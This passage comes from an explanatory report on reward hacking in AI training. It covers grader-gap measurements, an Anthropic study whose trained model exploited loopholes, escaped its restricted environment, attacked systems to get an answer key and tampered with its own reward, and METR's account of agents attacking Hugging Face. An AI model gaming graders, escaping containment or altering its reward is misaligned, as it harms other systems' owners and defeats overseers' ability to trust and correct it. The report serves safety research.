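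As a check, they measured a model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to hack its rewards. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second model trained this way, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned reward hacking less thoroughly. The method therefore seems to measure something real, although the o3 results come from one company's training run and mostly concern coding style.

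Reward-seeking is hard to train away because an honest model and a reward-seeking one can behave identically while being graded. Punishing bad behaviour may therefore teach the model only what the grader now punishes. Højmark and colleagues add that even a perfect grader may not be enough, because the model could behave differently when it isn't being graded.

Anthropic tested what happens when reward hacking goes largely unchecked. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Richard Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew had loopholes. The model learned to exploit the loopholes. In simulated security tests, it also broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems to get an answer key, and in other tests it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. Before this training, the model never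 made unauthorised attacks.

The graders were faulty, though nobody had altered them, and training on them produced a model that would alter its own reward. A seal on the reward code might have stopped the model from altering it, but would not have stopped the training that led to this behavior.

The study gives less support to Omohundro. The researchers found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the task, and it appeared well behaved when a test had no clear grader. This is only partly reassuring, because ordinary tests of its behaviour gave little sign of the problem. The researchers chose the faulty environments deliberately, but consider the result plausible for a training run without serious precautions against reward hacking.

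METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July seemed mainly interested in how their evaluation's scorer worked.

Other experiments suggest that fixing known loopholes one at a time may not be enough. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes models that practised some exploits and then became better at others they hadn't practised. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models improved in this way whether or not the researchers asked them to cheat, while Alibaba's Qwen models did so only when asked.

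Besides rewards, training documents can also influence a model's behavior. In preliminary experiments, Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents that only discuss a model's tendency to hack rewards can make it do so more or less often. Sealing the graders would not affect those documents.

Anthropic says reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage bad behaviour. Sealed graders would need a quick way to receive such repairs. A seal may be more useful for a grader that the developer keeps out of training. EleutherAI's test collection pairs each of 26 kinds of exploit with a grader that the exploit can fool, and it also includes one secure grader. An answer that passes a weak grader but fails the secure one is probably a hack. This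 comparison stays informative only if the developer doesn't train on the secure grader's verdicts, because a model trained on them could learn to satisfy that grader too.
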